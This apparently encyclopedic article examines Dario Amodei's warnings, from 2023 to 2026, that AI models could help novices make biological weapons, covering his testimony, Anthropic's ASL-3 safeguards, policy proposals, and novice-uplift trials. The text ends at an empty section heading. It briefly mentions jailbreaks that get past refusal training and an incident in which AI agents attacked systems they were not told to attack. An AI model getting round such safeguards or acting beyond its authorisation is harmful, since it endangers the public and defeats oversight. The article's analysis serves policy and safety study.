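# Dario Amodei on the risk of AI-enabled biological weapons

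## What has Dario Amodei said about AI and biological weapons since 2023?

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. Since 2023 he has warned governments that such models could enable people without expert training to make and release biological weapons. He has done so in congressional testimony, in interviews, in long essays on his own website and, in September 2026, in a briefing to the United Nations Security Council. His core warning has stayed much the same, but he has changed his estimate of how close the danger is and what he wants governments to do.

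Amodei's warnings are about large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on vast amounts of text that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Frontier models are the most capable LLMs at any given time. Amodei worries mainly about models giving uplift to novices, people with little or no laboratory experience in biology. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with other resources such as web search, so a model that only repeats what a search engine would find gives none, even if its answers look alarming. Novices also lack tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. If companies made their models refuse all questions about biology, they would shut out doctors and drug developers, because much of the field is dual-use research that can serve both medicine and weapons. Companies therefore rely on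 narrower safeguards, using training, filters and account bans to stop models from helping with harmful tasks.

Amodei has a background in biology, but not in virology or weapons research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he started his career as a biologist, hoping to find better treatments for major diseases, and moved into AI in 2014. He earned a doctorate in physics at Princeton University, studying the electrical activity of networks of nerve cells, then did postdoctoral research at Stanford University's medical school on measuring proteins that might reveal cancer. According to a press profile reposted on Readwise, he spent those early years extracting the eyeballs of dead salamanders. He went on to Google Brain, an AI research group, and then to OpenAI, where he was vice president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to the introduction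 in The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He knows laboratory work first-hand, but on weapons he depends on Anthropic's tests and on the specialists the company consults.

### The Senate testimony of July 2023

On 25 July 2023 Amodei testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. He grouped the risks of AI by when he expected them. He said existing models already raised problems of privacy, copyright, bias and misinformation. He thought that within two or three years models would become much better at science and engineering, and that people could misuse them to cause large-scale destruction, especially through biology. In the longer term, he thought systems able to act on their own might threaten humanity.

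Amodei's biological forecast drew on Anthropic's six-month study with biosecurity specialists. He told the senators that some steps in making a weapon depend on knowledge that nobody can find through Google or in textbooks, and that the models of 2023 could supply parts of it, though incompletely and unreliably. Extending the trend by two to three years, he saw a substantial risk that, without safeguards, AI would fill in "all the missing pieces," enabling many more people to carry out large-scale attacks.

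Amodei hedged this claim, though later retellings tend to omit the hedges. He was extrapolating from a trend and described a risk that would arise without safeguards, but he did not predict an attack. He did commit to a timeframe of two to three years from July 2023, which runs to the middle of 2026, and he told the senators that restraints on AI systems ought to be working by 2025 or 2026.

He asked Congress to require new and more powerful models to pass safety tests before release, including tests by outsiders, with biology among the first priorities. He compared such models to cars and airplanes, which are useful but can kill people if they are badly designed. He also wanted the government to secure the AI supply chain against theft, from chips to finished models, and to fund research on how to measure what models can do, because the science of testing them was still at an early stage.

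### Anthropic's own rules and the ASL-3 decision

Congress passed no testing law. In September 2023 Anthropic issued its own rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which require stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic modeled the policy on laboratory biosafety levels, which require stricter containment for more dangerous germs. Models then on the market fell under AI Safety Level 2. Anthropic would need the stricter safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) once a model could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

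In November 2024, Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he would not be surprised at all if a model needed ASL-3 in 2025, and would be very surprised if it took until 2030. In February 2025, he told the podcast ChinaTalk that Anthropic had tested whether models would give out hard-to-find information relevant to biological weapons. He said that the model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had done worse than any other Anthropic had tried, because nothing in it blocked such answers. He did not think DeepSeek's models were dangerous in this respect yet, but he was concerned about a more capable model being released with the same lack of safeguards, which Anthropic's rules for itself could not prevent.

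Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May 2025. By then it had defined the threshold as the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had ruled this out for every earlier model. It said it could no longer do so for Opus 4, but it did not say the model had crossed the threshold, and it called the step precautionary. The policy let the company apply a stricter standard before it was sure it needed one, and finish the assessment afterwards.

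Amodei later described the decision in firmer terms. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) writes that by mid-2025, on Anthropic's measurements, models "may" already have been giving people considerable uplift in parts of the work, "perhaps doubling or tripling" their chance of success, and that this led the company to conclude that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protection. Despite "may" and "perhaps", this January 2026 account suggests that Anthropic had found a danger, whereas the May 2025 announcement suggests that it had failed to rule one out. The announcement is the better guide to what the company knew when it made the decision.

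ASL-3 has two parts. The first makes it harder for outsiders or rogue employees to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could run a stolen copy without any safeguards. The second limits what ordinary users can get from the model, mainly through classifiers, which are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous ones during the conversation. Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding phrasings that get past this training, known as jailbreaks, so the classifiers serve as a second check. Anthropic aimed them at a narrow class of weapons-related requests to interfere as little as possible with ordinary biology.

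Classifiers cost money to run because a second program has to read everything that passes through the model. An early research version, which Anthropic described at the start of 2025, added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model. A year later, Amodei put the figure for some models at close to 5% of running costs. That is still a substantial expense for a company that sells access to its models at scale. He also said that some competitors use classifiers and some do not, that no law requires them to, and that a company that switched its classifiers off would save money while putting everyone else at risk.

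### From transparency to binding law

By this time Amodei was asking legislators for less than he had in 2023. In 2024 he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks, which the governor vetoed. In 2025 Anthropic supported two state laws, SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, which require large developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents but do not require outside testing for biological risk before release.

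Amodei explains this restraint in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026. He writes that it was clear to Anthropic in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day be able to produce biological weapons that could threaten millions, but much less clear how the risk would appear or how best to test for it. A law written too early could therefore burden companies with pointless duties and miss the real source of danger. He says Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary rules, where requirements of little value could take up most of the effort. He describes transparency as a way to collect evidence until someone could write a better law. He also admits that it had "felt like all that was possible" when few policymakers wanted anything more.

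The explanation is reasonable, but it fits 2024 and 2025 better than 2023. In his Senate testimony that year, Amodei conceded that the science of testing was immature but still asked for compulsory tests. The essay does not make clear whether he later changed his mind about the merits of compulsory testing or about what legislators would accept, since he gives both reasons.

In January 2026 Amodei was still mostly cautious. *The Adolescence of Technology* opens with a warning that nothing in it should convey "certainty or even likelihood", and in it he argues for limited rules until it is clearer whether the evidence supports stronger ones. He was less reserved about biology, which he called "by far the area I'm most worried about", because an attack could kill so many people and would be difficult to defend against. He believed that models were probably nearing the point where, without safeguards,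 they could guide someone with a science or engineering degree, but not one in biology, through the whole process of producing a biological weapon.

Amodei also made an exception for biology in his policy advice. For most risks he wanted transparency first and targeted rules later, but he thought the time for a targeted law on biological weapons might be coming soon, because Anthropic and other companies were learning what they could reasonably be required to do. He supported a law requiring firms that make DNA to order to screen orders for dangerous sequences, which US federal law did not require. He said this would complement safeguards on AI, not replace them. He was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, but thought rival states might agree on the narrow issue of biological weapons, since dictatorships do not want bioterrorism either.

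Five months later, Amodei abandoned that restraint. In his June essay, he writes that "the risks are clearly here" and calls for binding regulation. He again compares AI to airplanes, this time proposing a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. He changed his mind because Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown that frontier models could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security through cyberattacks. The essay presents no new evidence about biology. Amodei includes biology in the proposal because he believes such risks "may soon follow" and, as he explains in a footnote, attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology and the resulting catastrophe could be much larger.

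One of his two main requests was that a qualified third party test every model above a certain size for risks in four areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The other was that the government have the power to block or deter the release of a model that presents unacceptable risks in those areas, with protection against political favouritism.

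Anthropic published the details at the same time. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each would test its own models, publish a risk report at least every six months, and regularly give an independent evaluator access to its most capable models and an unredacted copy of the report. The evaluator would then publish a review and say whether it agreed with the company about the level of risk. Developers would have 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the government.

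Anthropic was more tentative than Amodei about the power to block a model's release. It set out a range of options and suggested that lawmakers might begin with a lighter version. Under one option, the responsible agency could step in only if a developer had skipped the required assessments or done them badly, or if the developer's own risk assessment or the outside evaluation had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not act on its own view of the danger. Under another option, it would have to go to court first. Such limits guard against an agency punishing companies for political reasons, a protection Amodei had also asked for. They also rely heavily on independent evaluators, a profession that Anthropic concedes is not yet mature.

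The second half of the framework covers what governments should do in case safeguards fail or an attacker never uses a well-guarded model. The company asks for mandatory screening by makers of synthetic DNA and of the benchtop machines that produce it, monitoring systems that can detect an unfamiliar germ early, and stockpiles of reusable respirators for essential workers. It also wants cleaner indoor air and faster development of vaccines and antiviral drugs. Most of these ideas are older than LLMs, as the company acknowledges in the framework, and they would also help against natural epidemics, so a government would have reason to adopt many of them even if it doubted everything Amodei says about AI.

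### The autumn of 2026 and the proposed ban

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for the whole AI industry to slow down, but biological weapons played only a small part in his case. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, lists bioterrorism among the risks of AI and links to a report that Anthropic had published two days earlier. According to the physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that report described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Two other developments had convinced Amodei to slow down. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of AI agents in an incident involving OpenAI had attacked computer systems that nobody had told it to attack. Under his three-step plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's,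 companies in democracies would coordinate on standards and pace, and democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Eleven days later, he returned to biology in a video briefing to the UN Security Council. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he named two main risks: misuse, for example by bioterrorists, and models that outgrow their developers' ability to control them. He proposed that states begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, Associated Press, 2026) adds that he asked governments to work out how to verify what models can do and to set common standards for testing. He was putting to rival states an idea from his January essay, that biology might be the one subject on which they could agree.

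A ban of this kind would overlap heavily with existing law. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The promise depends on the purpose of the work, whatever tools are used, so a government that designed a weapon with the help of an LLM would break it just as one that used textbooks would. Members must also prohibit and prevent such work by anyone on their territory. Since 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has required every UN member to outlaw the making of biological weapons by terrorists and other non-state groups.

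How much a new agreement would add depends on its wording, and the two news reports describe the proposal differently. Stanciuc writes of a ban on *using* AI to make biological weapons. That would mostly repeat existing prohibitions, although a declaration by the major powers might have some political value. Borenstein and Peltz write that countries would agree on not *letting* AI build such weapons. This goes further, because governments would have to make sure that AI developers test their models and keep safeguards on them, a duty that neither the convention nor the resolution spells out. Governments would also have to decide what to do about models that anyone can download, which no company can control after release.

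The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Negotiations on a system for checking compliance collapsed in 2001, after the United States rejected the draft. Amodei has asked states to learn to verify the capabilities of AI models, which would bring verification to the field of biological weapons for the first time, though it would cover only software and not laboratory work.

The American government did not welcome the idea of new institutions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same meeting that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structure", Borenstein and Peltz report. He was objecting to global governance of AI in general, not necessarily to measures on biological weapons. Exactly a year earlier, President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological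 Weapons Convention with the help of AI. The administration might therefore be more receptive to a proposal that strengthened the existing treaty than to a separate agreement on AI, but Amodei is not reported to have presented his proposal that way.

In November 2026 Amodei returned to domestic law in the second part of his essay on pacing, which sketches legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. Whether someone can misuse a model to build a biological weapon, he writes, depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them, and the right choices can make the risk very small, though never zero. His 2023 forecast was also conditional on safeguards. Of the five principles, risk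 assessment and testing bear most directly on biology. The speed limits address his newer fear that AI systems will build their own successors faster than anyone can check them.

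## Why does he think AI could put biological weapons within reach of more people?

Amodei gives his fullest answer in the second part of *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay of January 2026. He writes it as continuous prose, but it reduces to four premises:

1. Killing on a mass scale takes both a motive and the ability.
2. The two rarely meet in one person, because people able to release a plague tend to have a lot to lose.
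3. AI could give the ability to people who already have the motive.
4. Across millions of people and several years, at least one of them would use it.

He concludes that, unless companies and governments act to prevent it, there is a real danger of an attack that could kill or injure millions of people.

Amodei pictures the person who could release a plague today as someone with a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a disciplined temperament, who would need extraordinary malice or grievance to throw all that away. He thinks people who want to kill strangers are more often disturbed loners, who can carry out a school shooting but cannot make a biological weapon. He fears that an LLM would give such a loner a virologist's ability without a virologist's reasons for restraint. He adds that AI might also help existing experts do more damage, but he spends little time on them,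 and he discusses governments in another part of the essay.

He suggests that ability and motive may even be negatively correlated, so that skilled people are less likely than others to want to commit mass murder. That would strengthen his argument, but the argument doesn't depend on it. If skill and malice were unrelated, people with both would still be rare as long as each was rare, and spreading the skill would still produce more of them.

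### Bill Joy and the missing know-how

Amodei took the core of this argument from Bill Joy, a programmer who became chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy's essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired* (2000), warned about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, and biological and chemical weapons had usually required large programmes. Joy thought the new technologies would require none of these, which would put mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups. He wrote that knowledge alone would be enough to use them, and called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Amodei read the essay when it came out and says it affected him profoundly, but he finds it too pessimistic and rejects Joy's remedy of giving up whole areas of technology.

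Knowledge alone has turned out to be less useful than Joy expected. Anyone can now download the genomes of dangerous viruses, yet Amodei says that making a biological weapon still takes an enormous amount of expertise. He adds to Joy's argument by describing how AI might help people who lack that expertise. He worries less about a model reciting facts than about one guiding a person of average ability through a long process, working out what went wrong each time and suggesting what to try next. He compares this to a technical support line helping someone fix a computer, but over weeks or months. For the same reason, he is unimpressed when people trick a model into revealing a single piece of information, such as a virus's genome sequence, and announce that they have beaten its safeguards.

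If he is right about this, a virology quiz is a poor measure of the danger, and watching novices work with a model for a long time is a better test. This claim is also the most contestable step in his argument, because LLMs learn largely from written text, which contains little tacit knowledge. A model can suggest why an attempt failed, but the user has to notice the right things, describe them accurately and then do the work by hand.

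### Kaczynski, Ivins and Aum Shinrikyo

Amodei names three cases in which people had both the motive and the ability to do harm, two of them involving individuals. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was a mathematician with an ideological hatred of technology who killed three people with home-made bombs and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins was a biodefence researcher whom the FBI held responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. He died before any trial, and Amodei writes only that he "seems" to have been behind them.

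Kaczynski fits the argument well. He had intelligence, patience and a motive but no training in biology, so he resembles the person with a science degree in another field whom Amodei thinks models may soon be able to help. Ivins fits less well because he already had the expertise, so an LLM would have added little, and safeguards on one would not have stopped him. Amodei writes that contagious agents were beyond the abilities of even these people. That is plausible for Kaczynski but harder to know for Ivins, a biodefence professional who may not have wanted to start an epidemic.

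Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 14 people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, is the most informative of the three because it tried to make biological weapons and failed. In a footnote, Amodei says that its leader, Seiichi Endo, had trained in virology at Kyoto University and tried to produce anthrax and Ebola, but lacked the expertise and resources to succeed. The leader was in fact Shoko Asahara, and Endo was the cult's chief biological expert. Endo is a common example in biosecurity. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biotechnologist whom Amodei thanks for comments on drafts of the essay, often talks about him, according to Mother Jones' *The DNA of Deadly Pathogens Is Easy to Obtain*.

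The slip hides how the cult combined motive and skill. Asahara had the motive and the authority, while Endo and a few other educated followers had the skills, so no one needed to have both at the start. Amodei's picture of the virologist with too much to lose leaves out the possibility that a group like this recruits skilled people and gradually draws them into violence.

*Aum Shinrikyo*, a 2011 study by Yuki, Hough and colleagues, is the main source on the biological programme. The researchers, in a project led by former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult. The nonproliferation scholar Philipp Bleek worked on the study in its early stages and draws on it in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, where he corrects Amodei on two further points. The cult dabbled in several agents but seriously pursued only two, neither of which was Ebola. It also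 had ample resources, with millions of dollars to spend on unconventional weapons.

Lack of knowledge was certainly part of the failure. Endo was a virologist trying to work with bacteria, and Bleek writes that he lacked the tacit knowledge to do so. Danzig made the same point when he presented the study, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He said a trained person can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". That contrast would explain why the same group, with the same money, succeeded with sarin. It also supports Amodei's view that the cult wasn't missing published facts.

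But the cult had other problems too. According to CNAS, senior members exaggerated the progress of their projects to please Asahara, and police activity, though lax, alarmed the cult into shelving its weapons work several times. Rosenau (2001) argues in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that a paranoid group prone to fantasy is badly suited to the sound scientific judgement such work requires. Bleek calls the failure "over determined" because, if the cult had overcome the obstacle that stopped it, it would still have faced several others, including the difficulty of spreading a weapon effectively. He blames bungling about as much as the inherent difficulty of the task.

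A capable LLM might have made up for some of Endo's inexperience. It might even have told the cult's leaders that their product did not work. It could not have made them less paranoid or kept the police away. Aum's case therefore supports only the claim that expertise was one barrier among several, which is weaker than the claim Amodei draws from it. The case does support his belief that some people will keep trying. The cult returned to biological weapons after repeated failures, even though, according to Bleek, Asahara came to suspect that Americans had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

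Researchers have found that many terrorists, like Aum's recruits, are relatively well educated, which seems to conflict with the idea that capable people rarely want to kill. Amodei answers that this is to be expected if attacks are hard to carry out, because only able people succeed, even if few able people want to kill. He predicts that if AI removed the need for skill, less able people would begin to attack too, as they already do in crimes that take little skill, such as school shootings. His answer explains difficult attacks, but it explains less about educated terrorists who attack with guns or knives, which almost anyone can do.

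Better support for Amodei's view comes from people who have the skill to make dangerous viruses but don't use it to cause harm. In *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, Esvelt (2024) told a Senate committee that thousands of skilled people could already create infectious viruses, including some that scientists think could cause pandemics. If Esvelt is right, something other than a lack of ability is stopping these people from causing harm.

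### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple calculation with invented numbers helps show what the argument depends on. Suppose 1,000 people a year have the motive for a mass biological attack, 1% of them try, and 0.1% of attempts succeed. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one a century.

| Invented scenario | People with the motive each year | Share who try | Share of tries that succeed | Average time between attacks | Chance of at least one attack in ten years |
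|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 100 years | about 10% |
| AI triples the success rate | 1,000 | 1% | 0.3% | about 33 years | about 26% |
| Ten times as many people also try | 1,000 | 10% | 0.3% | about 3.3 years | about 95% |

Amodei's remark that models were "perhaps doubling or tripling" the likelihood of success concerns the third factor, as do trials that measure uplift in novices and the dispute over how much web search already provides. Safeguards on models and checks on DNA orders are meant to lower that factor. The first two factors concern whether violent people would choose biology at all. The table omits vaccines and respirators because they mainly change how many people die once an attack has succeeded.

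The tripled success rate in the table is for the whole process, from the first step to the release. Amodei's remark was about parts of the work, and help with those parts achieves little if people still can't complete another step.

The last row is the most alarming and the hardest to test, because a laboratory trial can measure how well novices do but not how many people would be tempted to try. The row also depends on the assumption that the newcomers would succeed as often as the people who would have tried anyway. Amodei describes the newcomers as less skilled and less disciplined, so their success rate would probably be lower.

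### Why biology comes before cyberattacks

Amodei ranks biological risk first, even though AI-led cyberattacks have already happened on a large scale, including in state espionage, and AI-enabled biological attacks have not. He does so because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people, and because he thinks defenders have at least some hope of keeping up with cyberattackers, or even outpacing them, if they invest enough.

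He thinks attackers have a lasting advantage in biology. A contagious agent spreads by itself, while defenders must detect the outbreak, produce vaccines and treatments, and quickly get them to very large populations. Unless they respond extremely fast, most of the harm will occur before the response takes effect. He accepts that better technology, some of it developed with AI, might one day shift the balance, but until then he regards prevention as the main defence.

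This reasoning applies to diseases that pass from person to person. He acknowledges that none of the attacks he cites involved such a disease, so they provide little evidence of how large the advantage would be. He bases his ranking on how bad a successful attack could be rather than on how often attacks occur.

His most speculative worry is mirror life. The molecules in living things, such as DNA and proteins, have a handedness, like a left or right glove, and all known life shares the same arrangement. A mirror organism would have the opposite one. In 2024 a group of prominent scientists published a letter warning against creating such organisms, because the enzymes that normally break down living matter might not work on them. Amodei writes that in the worst case, mirror organisms could spread without limit and destroy all life on Earth.

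According to the report published with that letter, scientists could plausibly create mirror bacteria within "one to few decades". Amodei says he is very uncertain about whether anyone could make them and what they would do. He raises the possibility that an AI far more capable than any that existed when he wrote could work out how to make them much sooner, and then help someone do it. This differs from his fear about loners and virologists, in which AI spreads an ability that experts already have, because AI would first have to create an ability that nobody has. Evidence about how much today's models help novices is therefore almost irrelevant to this concern.

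### Could checks on DNA orders stop an attacker?

One objection is that society can block biological weapons without restricting AI. If companies that make DNA to order checked every order for dangerous sequences and every customer for a legitimate purpose, an attacker might be unable to get the materials even with excellent advice from an LLM.

Amodei supports compulsory screening but replied in January 2026 that it did not exist. He cited an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. The numbers are right, but his description is imprecise. Esvelt, whose team ran the test with the FBI's approval, told the Senate that the team had ordered DNA fragments of the virus, not its complete sequence. The companies broke no law by sending them, and Esvelt said the virus "may or may not" cause a pandemic today. The test showed that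 the industry's checks were weak, but not that a novice could have used what arrived.

The rules on screening DNA orders have changed since Amodei wrote. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* traces them from voluntary guidance in 2010, which the government expanded in 2023, to a framework in 2024. That framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that declared they screened their orders. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced it with a stricter policy. Researchers with federal life sciences funding must now buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen orders with tools that a government standards agency has tested. Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

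The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and binds only those who accept federal research money. It does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear and biological threats. Suppliers may choose to screen every customer, but they are not required to. Two bills before Congress, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would extend the screening requirement, and NTI wants lawmakers to merge them into one that covers all suppliers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that American rules could spread abroad because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

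Amodei's statement that no federal rule required providers in general to screen their orders is therefore still true, though it is weaker support for his case than it was in January. The loner he worries about is unlikely to hold a federal grant. His other reply, that screening is only one tool and complements safeguards on AI, has support from specialists with no stake in AI companies' arguments. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the new policy, quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who considers screening necessary but only "one of many" measures and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. None of this shows that screening would be ineffective if Congress made it universal. A universal rule would lower attackers' success rate whichever model they used, including models without safeguards.

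### Would people who could attack want to?

Amodei says the best objection is another one, which he has rarely seen raised. Even if a model could help in principle, the people who would gain most from its help may not want to use it to make a biological weapon. Such a weapon could easily infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and offers nothing to someone who fantasizes about military-style combat. The work might also take months, even with a model explaining each step, and most disturbed individuals may not have the patience.

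He accepts that all of this is possible but considers it "very flimsy protection". Motives can change for any reason or none, and people have already used LLMs in other kinds of attack. The objection is also mainly about disturbed loners and leaves out ideological terrorists, such as the 9/11 hijackers, who are willing to prepare for a long time. He speculates that advances in biology might eventually allow attacks on people of a particular ancestry, which would give some attackers a new motive. He adds that the motive only has to appear once, however rare it is.

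That last point is overstated. In the invented example, a single person who tries has one chance in a thousand of succeeding, or three in a thousand with AI. One attacker is enough only if AI helps so much that almost anyone who tries will succeed, and whether models are anywhere near that is disputed. At lower success rates, the number of people who try matters a great deal. The hijackers show that terrorists can be patient, but their method did not require them to master a science. Aum likewise turned to chemical weapons when its attempts at biological weapons kept failing.

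A weakness of this objection is its assumption that motives are fixed. People who want to kill on a large scale may ignore biology now because it is so likely to fail. If AI made it more reliable, a larger share of them might try it.

Amodei says he would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted this along with his warning of a death toll in the millions. In a footnote, Amodei observes that serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings later became more common, because violent people copied one another and not because of any new technology. This pattern could support his bet or count against it, since a method can be available for decades without appealing to anyone, but a single notorious attack could prompt others to imitate it.

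## What have trials of novices using AI in biology found?

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they have tested how much AI helps novices with written plans, exam questions and harmless laboratory work. LLMs have usually helped a lot with written and computer-based tasks, but much less, if at all, with laboratory work.

### Written plans

In the earliest study, which Anthropic ran in 2023 and Amodei described to the Senate, specialists rather than novices questioned the models and judged the answers. Two studies published in early 2024 then compared people who had an LLM with people who had only the internet. RAND, an American research institute, had teams plan a biological attack and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' plans. OpenAI gave written tasks to 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Those using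 its GPT-4 model did slightly better, but chance could explain the difference. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic accepts the RAND result but argues that models improved substantially between late 2023 and mid-2025.

Anthropic's main evidence is a trial it ran before releasing Claude Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved. According to Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, the control group averaged 25% of the marks. People using Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, averaged 42%, and people using Opus 4 averaged 63%. Dividing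 by the control group's score gives an uplift of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

Few companies have run such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI developers and lists a trial only for Anthropic, though it apparently omits OpenAI's 2024 study.

Anthropic estimated that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would add significantly to it. Opus 4's uplift was therefore below the lower threshold, but so close to it that the company felt it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned the model over three days. They thought it substantially raised the risk in certain parts of the work, though it still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

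These ratios are the most likely source of Amodei's "doubling or tripling" remark, though he does not name the measurement. They don't show that anyone's chance of success rose by that much. A score of 63% means a plan earned 63% of the available marks, not that it had a 63% chance of working. A plan can improve in most respects and still contain one mistake that ruins it. Every participant made at least one error that Anthropic classed as a critical failure, although people with Claude made substantially fewer. If a critical failure means the plan would not have worked, the success rate was zero both with and without Claude.

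A ratio of scores could also understate the effect. Suppose a project has ten steps, all of which must go right, and an LLM raises a novice's reliability on each from 80% to 90%. The average score rises by an eighth, but the chance of completing all ten steps more than triples, from about 11% (0.8¹⁰) to about 35%. The trial is evidence that Claude helped people write better plans, but Anthropic describes such text-based trials as "substantially weaker proxies" for real attacks.

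Anthropic had also run a laboratory experiment in 2024 in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The company saw no sign of uplift, and everyone did surprisingly well, including those without AI. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many had suggested, but acknowledged that the experiment was very small and the procedures fairly basic. It then helped sponsor a much larger trial.

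### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI in biology, ran that trial from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest public randomized trial of its kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people, 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and LLMs. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

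The trial offered 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate so that nobody could make anything dangerous. They told participants the goal of each task but gave no instructions. Participants had to work out which supplies they needed and could try as often as they liked.

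People in the AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the results. Everyone received four hours of training in using LLMs before the researchers assigned the groups. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers registered this measure in advance, so they could not switch to a more favourable one afterwards.

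| Task | Success with LLMs | Success with internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| DNA assembly (core) | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 |
| Virus production (core) | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 |
| Measuring genetic material | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 |

Only four people with LLMs and five without completed the core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. A difference usually counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. The difference in cell culture narrowly missed that standard, at 5.9% (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with LLMs succeeded at cell culture, compared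 with 62.5% of those without, which was a significant difference (P = 0.025). That result needs some caution because the researchers tested several outcomes without making the standard stricter, and testing more outcomes makes it more likely that one will pass by chance.

The AI group appeared to do better on partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. The AI group also succeeded in cell culture about six days sooner. An attacker who got further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen, but the trial was too short to show whether the AI group's early lead would have led more of them to finish.

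Participants with LLMs became less convinced of their value as the weeks passed, while those without them became more convinced that they were missing out. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. People who used LLMs more did not do significantly better in cell culture. Amodei's comparison with a technical support line depends on users showing the model what has gone wrong, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image.

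### Why no effect and a doubling are both possible

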